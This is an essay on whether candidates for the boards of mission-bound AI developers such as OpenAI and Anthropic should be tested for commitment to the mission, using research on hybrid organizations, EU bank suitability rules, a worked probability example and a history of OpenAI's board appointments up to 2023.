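# Whether director vetting should test commitment to an AI lab's mission

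## What the boards of mission-bound AI labs do, and what a candidate can be tested for

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence, have each written a public purpose into their legal foundations. This makes them mission-bound developers, meaning AI companies whose charter or controlling body ties them to a public purpose besides profit. Like an ordinary company, a mission-bound developer answers to its owners, but it must also answer for its public purpose, and its board of directors is mainly responsible for holding it to that purpose.

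Before a director joins the board of a mission-bound AI lab, someone vets the candidate, such as the existing board, a controlling nonprofit or a group of trustees. Some people think this vetting need only cover ability and standing. Others think it should also establish whether the candidate cares about the mission, above all about the chance that advanced AI does catastrophic harm, and whether he or she will stand up to a chief executive.

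### What a director does

A board has final authority over a company but does not run it from day to day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the usual arrangement in a venture-backed start-up. The board hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets, pay and stock options, and advises on large decisions such as selling the company. Investors ask for board seats to reduce the risk of their investment. The directors answer to the stockholders, and the investors often hold most of the votes.

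All of this depends on information, and management has most of it. An outside director usually has another job and sees only what the executives choose to show, unless they ask for more. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and that this had hindered their work.

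Directors can delay a model's release just by asking for more data. Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the group of directors that oversees safety and can require the company to halt a release. He testified in the trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, finds this encouraging but points out that outsiders do not know when or why the committee used its powers.

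### Three ways to bind a company to a mission

The board of a charity has to uphold the charity's purpose, and board members may not take a share of the earnings. Where a charity owns a business, outside investors can profit from the business but typically get no seat on the charity's board, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. OpenAI has this type of arrangement. Its *Our structure* page says that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the business, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. However, most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so the people who can dismiss the Group's directors are largely those directors themselves.

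OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit, but the law does not set how much weight each gets. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its planned stock-market listing, gives the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". On safety and security, however, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, a condition that the attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted on.

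Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but generally carries the power to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust changes who chooses directors but not their legal duties. Its power is limited because Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on the remaining seats after the listing.

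Whatever form a company takes, a few directors decide the hard cases, so the choice of directors matters a great deal.

### Four qualities

Bank supervisors in the European Union have had to write down what they look for in a director. Their lists are a useful starting point, although a failing bank and a dangerous AI model pose different risks.

Competence is the knowledge and experience that the work needs. In their *Draft Joint Guidelines on the Assessment of the Suitability of Members* (2026), the EU's securities and banking authorities, ESMA and EBA, want every director to have an up-to-date understanding of the business and its risks. They tell banks to look beyond degrees and years of service to what the person did in earlier posts, and they accept experience from academic or administrative work as well as from management. Supervisory directors need this knowledge so that they can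 challenge the managers.

Stature is the standing that makes employees, investors and governments listen. The regulators' closest criterion is reputation, but they presume a person has good repute unless objective grounds, such as a conviction for fraud, suggest otherwise, so many people unknown to investors would pass. Stature also doesn't guarantee knowledge of AI. After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board included Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary. Fortune (2023) described the two as heavy hitters but also quoted a board adviser, Greg Lau of RSR Partners, on the need for directors more deeply versed in AI and the debate about where it is going.

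Commitment to the mission is readiness to put the stated public purpose first even when that harms the interests of the company or the director. It differs from loyalty to the company or its chief executive, and the two can conflict in a crisis. The criteria that ESMA and EBA set out for knowledge, reputation and independence include no obvious equivalent. The closest is a requirement that directors be able to contribute to an appropriate culture and corporate values. Perhaps banks can do without this commitment because an outside supervisor protects the public's interest. A mission-bound developer relies far more on its own board for that.

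Independence can mean two things. Formal independence means having no job, large shareholding or business tie that gives a director a stake in the decision. Independence of mind is the habit of forming one's own judgement and voicing it against management or colleagues. ESMA and EBA require independence of mind from every director but formal independence only from some. They warn that a person with no ties may still lack the behavioural skills to disagree.

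A questionnaire can establish formal independence. The ECB's *Guide to fit and proper assessments* (2021) treats a debt to the bank of more than €200,000 (excluding private mortgages) or a shareholding above 1% as material in principle. Independence of mind is much harder to assess. The European supervisors ask whether a person can question managers, challenge colleagues' proposals and resist groupthink, but the ECB acknowledges in a footnote that, in a new post, this can be seen and assessed especially once the person has started. The joint guidelines that the ECB quoted in 2021 called for "courage, conviction and strength" in challenging others. The 2026 draft no longer mentions courage, possibly because it is hard to document, and calls instead for the ability to present one's views and to assess and challenge proposals critically.

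### Two invented candidates

Suppose an AI lab is considering two candidates for its board. The first has run a large insurance company for twelve years, sits on two other boards, and once led a firm through a regulator's investigation. Government officials return her calls. Her only known comment on AI risk is some general optimism in a letter to shareholders. The second has spent ten years studying how AI systems behave when they can tell they are being tested. He has published a good deal, some of it unwelcome to the labs, and has never sat on a board. He left a junior post at the lab four years ago.

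Under the draft bank rules, his old job would not create a presumption that he lacks independence, because the presumptions based on employment cover current employees and people who held the most senior posts within the past three years. But if her insurance company is a material customer of the lab, that would create a presumption that she lacks independence, though the lab could contest it with its supervisor.

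Suppose management wants to release a new model next week, but the safety staff object because they think the tests were too short to rule out a dangerous ability. The board paper gives their objection one paragraph and recommends release.

The executive would probably ask whether the company followed its own procedure, who signed off, and what a month's delay would cost. These are good questions, and if the procedure has a gap, she may well find it before he does. But the objection itself is technical and she cannot evaluate it, so she has to decide whom to trust, and in her experience somebody objects to every launch. She would probably vote for release with a condition or two.

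The researcher would probably ignore the summary and ask for the test results, then to hear from the people who objected. He is more likely than the executive to vote for delay, but also more likely to handle it badly. He may not know that a director can commission an outside review or have the minutes record a dissent. He specializes in gaps in testing and may treat each one as decisive. He could be entirely right and still lose by nine votes to one, whereas if the executive became convinced, her colleagues would follow her and management would have to bargain.

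Both predictions could fail, because neither career is much evidence of independence of mind. An executive near retirement, with nothing left to prove, can easily dissent, but a researcher whose friends work at the lab may find it harder. Safety researchers argue about this. When the researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, some of those who replied to his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) assumed that a director has to soften what he writes in public, but they disagreed about whether the influence was worth it.

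### The two positions

People who would test candidates only for ability and standing can point out that the law binds every director to the mission, whatever he or she privately believes, much as a judge must apply a statute she would have voted against. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the public-benefit provisions even if the company's special trust stock passed to someone with no obligation to the mission.

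Those who oppose testing for commitment also have practical reasons. Any candidate can speak warmly about safety in an interview, so a test of belief may select for good interviewees. A board chosen for its members' convictions might also fall into the groupthink that bank regulators want directors to resist. Directors can learn what their duty requires, and those who sit on both OpenAI boards must attend yearly training on it. A director needs ability to do the job well but may not need strong feelings about the mission.

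The reply is that directors will not use a duty none of them cares about. A director who must balance three interests can nearly always find a balance that favours release. Even where only the mission counts, somebody has to notice that a decision raises a safety question and want to pursue it, and a board won't use its power to halt a model unless a director proposes it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) applies the same reasoning to appointments. The group argues that the Foundation's right to hire and fire the Group's board would be strong if directors were loyal solely to the mission, but is "effectively meaningless" if the directors on both boards are loyal primarily to the company. The OpenAI Foundation conceded part of the point when it announced Christiano's appointment, saying that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing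 assumptions".

The comparison with a judge is weaker than it looks, because a judge hears both parties while a director hears mostly from management. A director who does not care much about the answer can do the duty honestly on the papers provided and never learn that there was another side. This matters more when directors have wider discretion, and a duty to balance competing interests gives them about as much discretion as any duty does.

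Sceptics of testing have a stronger case when they doubt that anyone can detect commitment before an appointment. The ECB's footnote about independence of mind probably holds for commitment as well. But ESMA and EBA also tell banks to consider a candidate's past behaviour, and someone who has resigned over a principle, published a finding that an employer disliked, or voted alone has left evidence that no interview could supply. Such records are rare, and the lack of one proves little, since many capable people have never faced such a choice.

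Part of the disagreement shrinks when the question is about the whole board rather than one seat. ESMA and EBA judge a board's knowledge collectively. Not every member needs to be an accountant, but enough members must know each subject to discuss it. If commitment worked the same way, the insurance executive and the researcher could both belong on the board, and the dispute would be over how many committed directors it needs. One is probably too few, because that director would have nobody to discuss the objection with.

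A test for commitment also needs to settle what the candidate should be committed to. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes a structure in which mission and commercial success "advance together". Not For Private Gain objects to the reading that OpenAI serves its mission mainly by making useful AI tools, because that would describe any AI company. It prefers to start from OpenAI's Charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building such AI first, and to help it instead. On that reading, the mission can require OpenAI to give up its own lead. A director who sincerely believes that AI benefits humanity through useful products would vote for the disputed release and consider that vote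 loyal to the mission.

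## What earlier research found about choosing people for their commitment

Researchers were studying how to hire for commitment well before AI labs had boards. Most of them looked at schools, charities and small lenders, where pay is modest and employers hope that staff care about the work. Corporate finance researchers studied directors separately, and mostly asked whether a board keeps its chief executive in check.

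### Staff who share a purpose

The economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak make the case for matching people to missions in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). The paper presents a mathematical model and no data. In the model, an employer wants a project to succeed but cannot observe how hard the worker tries, so it offers a bonus for success. Some workers also get satisfaction from the success itself if they believe in the project's purpose.

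In the simplest version of the model, the worker's effort e equals the probability that the project succeeds, and that effort costs the worker e²/2. If success brings a bonus b and a private satisfaction θ, the worker chooses e = b + θ. The employer values success at π and picks the bonus that maximizes (π − b)(b + θ), which is b = (π − θ)/2, or zero once θ exceeds π. Suppose π is 0.8. A worker who does not care about the mission (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker with θ = 0.4 gets half that bonus and succeeds 60% of the time. After paying the bonus, the employer keeps an average of 0.36 from the worker who cares and 0.16 from the one who does not.

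Besley and Ghatak argue that workers who can choose among employers tend to end up with one whose mission they share, and that these employers can then use weaker financial incentives. They also warn that people who joined for one version of a mission may resist changing it, so a well-matched organization can become conservative.

A director's work is similar in that nobody can easily see how carefully a director reads the board papers, and a bonus for a good safety decision would be hard to write into a contract. But in the basic model people's preferences are known, whereas the difficulty in vetting directors is finding them out. The model also relies on people sorting themselves. A badly paid teaching job puts off people who don't like teaching, but a board seat at a famous AI lab brings prestige and contacts and will attract people whatever they think of the mission.

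The best-known field study, Battilana and Dorado's *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (2010), compares how two lenders in Bolivia built their workforces. Both made small loans to poor entrepreneurs and had to cover their own costs. Banco Solidario, or BancoSol, grew out of a nonprofit in 1992. It needed both banking and social-work skills, so it hired bankers and social workers and planned to train each group in the other's trade. The groups grew to resent each other and fought so much that the bank could barely operate. Caja de Ahorro y Préstamo Los Andes opened three years later, aware of BancoSol's trouble. It hired university graduates with almost no work experience, trained them as loan officers who would care about both the borrowers and the accounts, and tied their pay to the number and quality of their loans. Los Andes grew slowly at first but held together better, and BancoSol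 later moved towards the same approach.

Battilana and Dorado conclude that hiring and training are the crucial early means of building an identity that balances the two aims. They also found that these policies can reduce the tension only to a limited extent. Their study covers two lenders in one industry and one country, and the lender that did better could learn from the other's mistakes.

This study doesn't quite support hiring for commitment, though people sometimes cite it for that. BancoSol had plenty of committed people, with social workers committed to the borrowers and bankers to sound lending. Los Andes looked for people with no prior attachment and built their commitment through training and pay. A lab cannot do this with directors, who usually arrive in mid-career or later, meet a few times a year, and are appointed mostly for their experience.

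*Cracking the organizational challenge of pursuing joint social and financial goals* (Battilana, 2018) identifies three approaches to hiring in organizations with both a social and a commercial aim. Some hire novices, some hire specialists from each side, as BancoSol did, and some look for people who already value both. Battilana's example of the third approach comes from Marya Besharov's study of an American natural-foods retailer, which employed some idealists and some people who mainly wanted to sell groceries. Managers who held both sets of values eased the friction between the two groups and, over time, helped them identify with the company as a whole. The retailer favoured such managers for promotion.

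This is better evidence for selecting on commitment, but the retailer had watched these managers at work before it promoted them. A large European cooperative bank that Battilana also describes had done the same, training its senior managers for years and weighing their attachment to its values at promotion. A lab that appoints an outside director hasn't seen that person at work in this way. All of this research concerns employees, and Battilana lists the effect of a board's composition among the questions that need more study.

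### Strict boards and friendly boards

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), explain why an independent-minded board can know less than a friendlier one. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. If he tells the directors what he knows, they give him better advice, but they can also use the information to interfere with projects he wants to control. A chief executive who faces strict directors therefore has a reason to hold back, and the board then does both jobs badly. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can be better off with a board that is somewhat friendly to management.

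Like Besley and Ghatak's paper, this is a theory, but some survey evidence fits it. Directors who say their main role is to monitor management report taking less part in boardroom discussion than directors whom the chief executive often asks for advice. The survey cannot show what causes this difference, since chief executives may ask for advice from people they already like.

This argument helps the case against testing candidates for readiness to dissent. If a lab's chief executive knows that a director was chosen for her willingness to oppose him, he may tell her less. OpenAI's board complained in 2023 that its chief executive had not been candid with it, which at least shows that directors of a mission-bound developer can run short of information.

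I think the argument loses some force at an AI lab, for two reasons.

Adams and Ferreira measure a board's success by what shareholders gain, but a friendly board that gives excellent advice may still miss a danger that falls mostly on the public. In their model, the chief executive also decides what the board learns. If safety staff send their test results straight to a committee of directors, the chief executive can withhold less. A company can also separate the jobs of advising and monitoring, as German companies do with a supervisory board that sits apart from the managers.

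Corporate law and stock-exchange rules have mostly relied on formal independence, and by 2021 about 86% of directors at large American companies met that standard. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, asked whether independence was the right measure. They calculated the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, which they call co-option. If six of nine directors joined after the chief executive, co-option is two-thirds, even if none of the six has any other tie to the company.

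Coles and colleagues found that boards monitor less as the share of co-opted directors, those appointed after the chief executive took office, rises. The chief executive becomes less likely to lose their job for poor performance, and their pay rises without a matching increase in how closely it follows results. Investment also rises. The number of independent directors who were there before the chief executive explained the quality of monitoring better than the usual measure of independence. Later research has linked co-opted directors to corporate wrongdoing.

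These are correlations across many companies, and chief executives who stay long enough to see most of the board replaced are often successful. Co-option is also only a rough measure of loyalty. Anthropic's chief executive is one of its founders, so every later director would count as co-opted, including those whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected without needing his approval. When vetting a director, a selector can usefully ask who wanted this person on the board and whether the chief executive had a say, and can answer from the record without judging anybody's character.

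### Boards with two kinds of member

French enterprises that hire and train the long-term unemployed come closer to the situation of a mission-bound developer. They sell what their trainees produce, so they must divide each trainee's day between production and sessions with a social worker. Pache, Battilana and Spencer (2018), in *Keeping an Eye on Two Goals*, found that enterprises whose governance mixed people from the social and commercial sides were more likely to go through crises that absorbed their leaders' attention. The mixed enterprises that avoided such crises had a stable division of decision rights between the two groups and a regular way to help each understand the other.

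In *Managing Attentional Challenges in Social Enterprises* (2019), the same researchers describe boards on which one camp holds a stable majority but still considers the minority's view. Usually one director explains each side to the other. The researchers do not claim that the majority must come from the social side. Their later paper, *An Integrative Model of Hybrid Governance* (2023), adds that a board's leaders can narrow the gap in outlook between members and keep senior managers involved in decisions.

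In *Strengthening Hybrid Board Governance* (Stanford Social Innovation Review), Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay turn these findings into advice and use OpenAI's 2023 crisis as an example of what goes wrong when a board doesn't follow it. They recommend a board with experience of both social and commercial work, and at least one leader who connects the two. Their model is Pierre Choux, who chaired the board of IDEES, a French group that places unemployed people in temporary work. He met directors individually between meetings, relayed arguments between the two sides, and had senior managers present their own projects to the board.

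The advice is sensible, but it selects people on career history, which is a weak guide to commitment. Someone who has run a hospital charity for twenty years may have no view about AI risk. The trade-offs differ too. Directors of a French training enterprise face the same choice about trainees' time every week and can see how it turned out, so they learn each other's judgement. An AI lab's directors may have to decide whether to halt a powerful model only once or twice in a term, and under time pressure.

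A lab could also assign directors roles and worry less about their beliefs. In *Round Hole, Square Peg*, Bacq, Battilana and Bovais studied a cooperative bank that trained each decision-maker to champion either its social or its commercial goal. The champions rejected any proposal that did not fit both. A lab could similarly ask certain directors to argue the safety case at every release, whatever their private opinions. But the bank spent years teaching people their roles, and a director who argues a case only because it was assigned will probably give way sooner than one who believes it.

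### How bank supervisors look for independence of mind

European bank supervisors are among the few authorities that have tried to test a director's character before appointment. ESMA and EBA divide independence of mind into freedom from conflicts of interest serious enough to impair a director's judgement and the behavioural skill to disagree with managers and colleagues.

To check for conflicts of interest, the supervisors rely on documents in which the candidate declares loans, shareholdings, family ties and other posts, and the bank explains how it will handle any that matter. A conflict does not automatically rule a person out, because the bank can often manage it, for example by keeping the director out of certain decisions. To judge behaviour, the supervisors use softer evidence, such as the bank's own assessment and the candidate's past conduct, especially inside the same bank. The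 ECB also interviews candidates, and routinely interviews new chief executives and chairs at the top of the major banking groups.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often the behavioural half stops anyone. A supervisor with doubts can raise them with the bank, which can withdraw the name before any refusal is recorded. Banks may also avoid proposing people who would struggle to pass. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show whether the test works or is barely applied. Still, the behavioural half clearly has less force. A loan above the ECB's threshold creates a presumption that the candidate has to answer, but never having been known to disagree with anyone does not.

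Bank supervisors expect banks to keep assessing directors after they take office, when there is real behaviour to look at. A lab could do the same by giving new directors a short first term and reviewing how they used it, provided the reviewer isn't the chief executive they were supposed to challenge.

### What a candidate says, and what a candidate has done

The easiest evidence of commitment to collect is what the candidate says. A selector can ask why the person wants the seat, what would lead them to vote against a release, and how the lab's mission might conflict with its revenue. A candidate who has never thought about AI risk will usually show it within half an hour, and one who thinks the subject is nonsense may say so.

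The lab's mission and the usual arguments about safety are public, so a capable executive can learn the right vocabulary for an interview over a weekend. She may not be lying, because people who want a job often persuade themselves that they care about what it requires. Interviews are therefore better for finding out whether someone understands the mission than whether she would make sacrifices for it.

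Past conduct is harder to invent than stated commitment. A selector can check whether a candidate funded safety research, worked on it, or raised the subject in public before the seat became available. An interest that began around the time the candidate was first approached deserves less weight. But much of this conduct requires no sacrifice. Signing an open letter takes a minute, and a researcher whose employer wants safety papers is doing their job by publishing them. Such a record shows interest, and perhaps competence, but not what the person would do if acting on that interest went against their own advantage.

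A sacrifice the candidate has made, such as resigning over a principle or casting a lone vote, is more direct evidence of commitment. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. It works when someone who holds the conviction would make the sacrifice and someone who is pretending would not. A selector has to consider how much the sacrifice mattered to that particular person. Giving up a salary means little to someone with a fortune, and a resignation that led straight to a better job may not have been a sacrifice.

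A record of making sacrifices for a principle can also mislead. Some people quarrel with every employer, and a dissent may reflect a grudge, bad judgement or stubbornness. The selector should find out what the person objected to, whether the objection was reasonable given what was known then, and whether colleagues who disagreed still thought it was made in good faith. They would probably learn more from calling former colleagues on both sides of the argument than from another interview.

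The larger objection is that such records are rare. Some committed people took their stand in a private meeting or under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders don't know about it. People who resign on principle may also lose the careers that would have given them the stature a board wants. A strict test would therefore turn away many good candidates and leave a small circle of people, many of whom know one another and have read the same things. They may agree so readily that nobody on the board argues the other side.

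### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose 30% of the people a lab might appoint are committed to its mission. In an interview, 80% of the committed candidates and 30% of the others pass. When candidates must instead show a record of personal sacrifice, 50% of the committed and 5% of the others pass. The board has seven directors, and at least four must be committed for it to act against management.

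Out of 1,000 candidates, 300 are committed. Of these, 240 pass the interview, as do 210 of the other 700, so 53% of those who pass are committed. Only 150 committed candidates and 35 others pass the record test, so the share is 81%. If each pick is independent of the rest, the chance that the board can act is the sum of the probabilities that it has exactly four, five, six or seven committed directors.

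| | No test | Interview | Costly record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates who pass | 100% | 45% | 18.5% |
| Committed among those who pass | 30% | 53% | 81% |
| Candidates needed, on average, to fill seven seats | 7 | 16 | 38 |
| Chance that at least four of seven are committed | 13% | 57% | 97% |

The best argument for testing is that a modest improvement in each pick makes a large difference to the board, because a majority requires several good picks. This argument depends on assumptions that a real lab could not count on.

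A lab may have only twenty candidates with enough competence and stature, rather than 38, and about four of them would pass the record test. If the lab appoints those four and fills the other three seats by interviewing the people who failed, only about 38% of the interviewed appointees would be committed, because the record test has already selected many of the best. The chance of a board that can act is then about 78%, still much better than with interviews alone.

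Candidates will also adapt. If coaching helps 60% of uncommitted candidates pass the interview instead of 30%, the committed share of those who pass drops to 36%, and the chance of a committed majority falls from 57% to 22%. The record test is harder to game, but once labs reward dissent, ambitious people have a reason to dissent in ways that look brave and carry little risk. If 15% of uncommitted candidates could pass that test instead of 5%, the chance of a committed majority would fall from 97% to 69%.

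The picks also aren't really independent, because the same few people usually choose several directors. If these people misjudge one candidate, they will probably misjudge the next in the same way. In the extreme case, where either all seven directors are committed or none are, the chance of a board that can act equals the chance that a single pick is right, which is 81% with the record test, 53% with the interview, and 30% with no test. Having different people fill different seats would reduce this risk.

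The example also treats every committed director as willing to vote against management, though some may lack the independence of mind to do so. If only half of the committed directors chosen by interview would do it, the chance falls from 57% to about 9%. This should be less of a problem with directors chosen for a record of personal sacrifice, because most people with such a record have already opposed somebody powerful.

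Sceptics of testing can change the assumptions in their favour. Perhaps two committed directors are enough, because the others will listen to a well-made case and vote with them. Then a board chosen with no test can act 67% of the time, and one chosen by interview 96% of the time. That leaves little reason to shrink the pool by asking for a record of sacrifice. Or perhaps more than 30% of candidates are committed, because the lab's reputation attracts people who share its mission, as Besley and Ghatak would expect of an employer with a clear purpose. If the share is 60%, an untested board has a committed majority 71% of the time. If it is 10%, even the record test produces a committed majority only 56% of the time, and the lab would need to consider about 74 people to fill its seats.

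These calculations leave out the possible harm of too much agreement. With the record test, all seven directors are committed 23% of the time, and such a board might argue too little or share a mistaken idea of what the mission requires. A lab could reserve some seats for people chosen on competence and stature alone. If five seats required passing the record test and two did not, the chance of a committed majority would be about 86%, the lab would need to find around 29 candidates instead of 38, and all seven directors would be committed only about 3% of the time.

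## How OpenAI chose its directors from 2015 to mid-2023

Until late 2023, the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit chose one another, and no outside body like Anthropic's trust took part. OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, does not mention the board, and the published accounts of the appointments mention no test of commitment in the bylaws. The evidence of what OpenAI wanted from each director comes from announcements, tax filings, a grant write-up and press reports. Testimony in Musk v. Altman, the suit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose, added to this evidence in 2026. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

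### The founders and those who followed

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, written the day after the board dismissed Altman, reconstructs the board's membership from tax filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles. Most of the dates below come from it. OpenAI rarely explained why it chose a director, so the reasons in the last column are inferences from each person's background.

| Director | On the board | Background | Quality favoured |
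|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 2015 to February 2018 | Co-founder and early funder | Stature |
| Sam Altman | From 2015 | Co-founder, later chief executive | Competence |
| Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever | By the end of 2017 | Co-founders and senior staff | Competence |
| Holden Karnofsky | March 2017 to autumn 2021 | Head of a foundation concerned with AI risk | Commitment |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 to January 2023 | Founder of LinkedIn, venture investor | Stature |
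| Adam D'Angelo | From April 2018 | Chief executive of Quora, former technology chief of Facebook | Competence |
| Sue Yoon | September 2018 to November 2019 | Worked at a venture capital firm | Competence |
| Tasha McCauley | By the end of 2018 | Technology entrepreneur | Formal independence |
| Shivon Zilis | 2019 or 2020 to March 2023 | Adviser to OpenAI, close to Musk | Competence |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 to July 2023 | Former congressman and CIA officer | Stature |
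| Helen Toner | From September 2021 | AI policy researcher, formerly at Karnofsky's foundation | Commitment and competence |

OpenAI explained two of the later choices. When it announced Hurd, it said its goal required expertise in public policy as well as technology. It described Toner as an AI policy expert whose appointment would help it deploy its systems safely. But Loeber found no announcement for Hoffman or Yoon and could not establish when or how McCauley joined. On one day in March 2019, OpenAI's blog listed Zilis as a director while its home page listed Yoon instead. Despite this loose record-keeping, OpenAI may have chosen its directors through a careful private process, but nobody has described one.

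The founders did make one judgement about character. Altman testified that he and his co-founders believed no single person should control artificial general intelligence, and that Musk wanted "total control" of any for-profit company at the start. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that the other founders asked Musk what would happen to the company when he died, and he replied that he might pass it on to his children. Altman said he was not comfortable with this.

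This account comes from one litigant describing another. OpenAI said in 2018 that Musk was leaving the board to avoid potential conflicts of interest, and Altman suggested at the trial that Musk had lost confidence in the organization. Still, the founders were judging someone they had worked with for two years.

### The seat that came with a grant

Karnofsky's appointment is the clearest case of someone joining the board to represent a concern about safety. He ran Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on reducing the risks of advanced AI. In March 2017 it recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky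 planned to visit about once a week and to argue for policy analysis, basic research and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

Open Philanthropy was judging OpenAI at the same time. It visited the office and talked to OpenAI's leaders, other organizations and its own technical advisers, then described the leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". It also recorded that the two had disagreed in the past, when OpenAI stressed distributing AI broadly and Open Philanthropy thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secure.

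Two of Open Philanthropy's advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were then researchers at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. In 2021 Karnofsky left the board because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic.

Karnofsky's best-documented act as a director was his objection to the "capped-profit" company that OpenAI created beneath the nonprofit in 2019. The company could pay investors a return up to a limit. The New Yorker's Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, whom the blogger Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, report that Karnofsky thought the plan severely undervalued the nonprofit and said he could not support it in good faith. Notes from the time record him voting against it. A lawyer for the board then warned that a dissent might invite investigation, and the minutes recorded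 an abstention, apparently without his consent. OpenAI replied that several employees remember him abstaining, and it produced the minutes.

If the notes are right, a director chosen for his commitment also showed independent judgment, though he was outvoted. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, credits him with encouraging OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but adds that a single director's effect on a board is hard to prove. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many regard AI risk as a priority.

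Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked Toner to take over his seat. A commenter on the timeline corrected him, noting that the arrangement with Open Philanthropy ran for only three years, so Karnofsky could have recommended Toner but not imposed her. So after 2020, no rule reserved a seat for anyone concerned with AI risk, and Toner's place depended on the votes of her fellow directors.

### What the rule on financial stakes covered

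When OpenAI created the capped-profit company, it announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in it at one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. On a board of nine, at least five directors would therefore have no stake.

OpenAI's rule that only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it tested formal independence. The rule was fairly strict for a technology company, but it missed a good deal. Altman, the chief executive, held no equity in OpenAI, so he did not count towards that minority. The rule also did not cover interests in other companies. D'Angelo was developing Poe, a chat platform that partly used OpenAI's technology and partly competed with it, and Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned when that work began.

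The rule did not cover personal loyalties either. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers showed messages suggesting that Zilis had kept Musk informed of the board's decisions after he left, according to KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children, and Local News Matters (2026) called their relationship "close and complicated". Yet she did not always go along with management. She testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the directors, and that she had raised concerns about Altman internally a couple of times, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

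Farrow and Marantz report that Altman had privately promised his fellow directors Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign as chief executive if they both thought it necessary, and that the rest of the board was alarmed to learn of this later. All three men confirmed the pact, though Altman disputed that he had offered it in exchange for the job, and Brockman called it informal. Two directors thus had a power over the chief executive that their colleagues did not know about and that a declaration of shareholdings would not have revealed.

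### Nine directors become six

Three directors left in the first seven months of 2023. Hoffman left first, citing potential conflicts with his investments. He may not have wanted to leave. Gwern, an independent writer who collects material on OpenAI, lists a report headlined "Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board", and the commenter on Loeber's timeline says Altman forced Hoffman out.

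Zilis resigned in March. Loeber found no stated reason, but the commenter connects her departure to Musk's growing public criticism of OpenAI. Hurd left in July to run for president, which would have been hard to do while serving on a charity's board because American law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns.

None of the directors who left in early to mid-2023 did so over safety, and the board did not replace them. In 2018, by contrast, it had found D'Angelo within two months of Musk's departure. By July 2023 the board consisted of three employees, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and three outsiders, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* argues that the board had always mixed public-benefit and corporate interests, and had now arguably tilted away from the corporate side.

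Zvi argues in *OpenAI #12* that Altman blundered by not filling these seats, having begun with five loyal directors out of nine, even without Sutskever, and let three of them go. The five must include Zilis, whose loyalty to Altman is doubtful given the trial evidence. If Altman did push Hoffman out, he cannot have been guarding his majority very closely. Loeber thinks the November dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed.

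### The search for a safety expert

The board argued over replacements for much of 2023, and perhaps for longer. Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* summarizes a New York Times report that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, including over who should fill the empty seats. Hoffman left only ten months before Altman's dismissal, so some of the fighting must have started before the seats were vacant.

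Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and the author of *The Optimist* (2025), gives the most detailed account. According to TBPN's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a digest of her reporting, the board was deadlocked for a year over which AI safety expert to add, and Altman and Brockman repeatedly blocked candidates whom other directors wanted. The digest names one of those candidates, apparently Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy, but it garbles her name. It also misspells McCauley's name, so it is weak evidence for details. It names no candidate from Altman's side.

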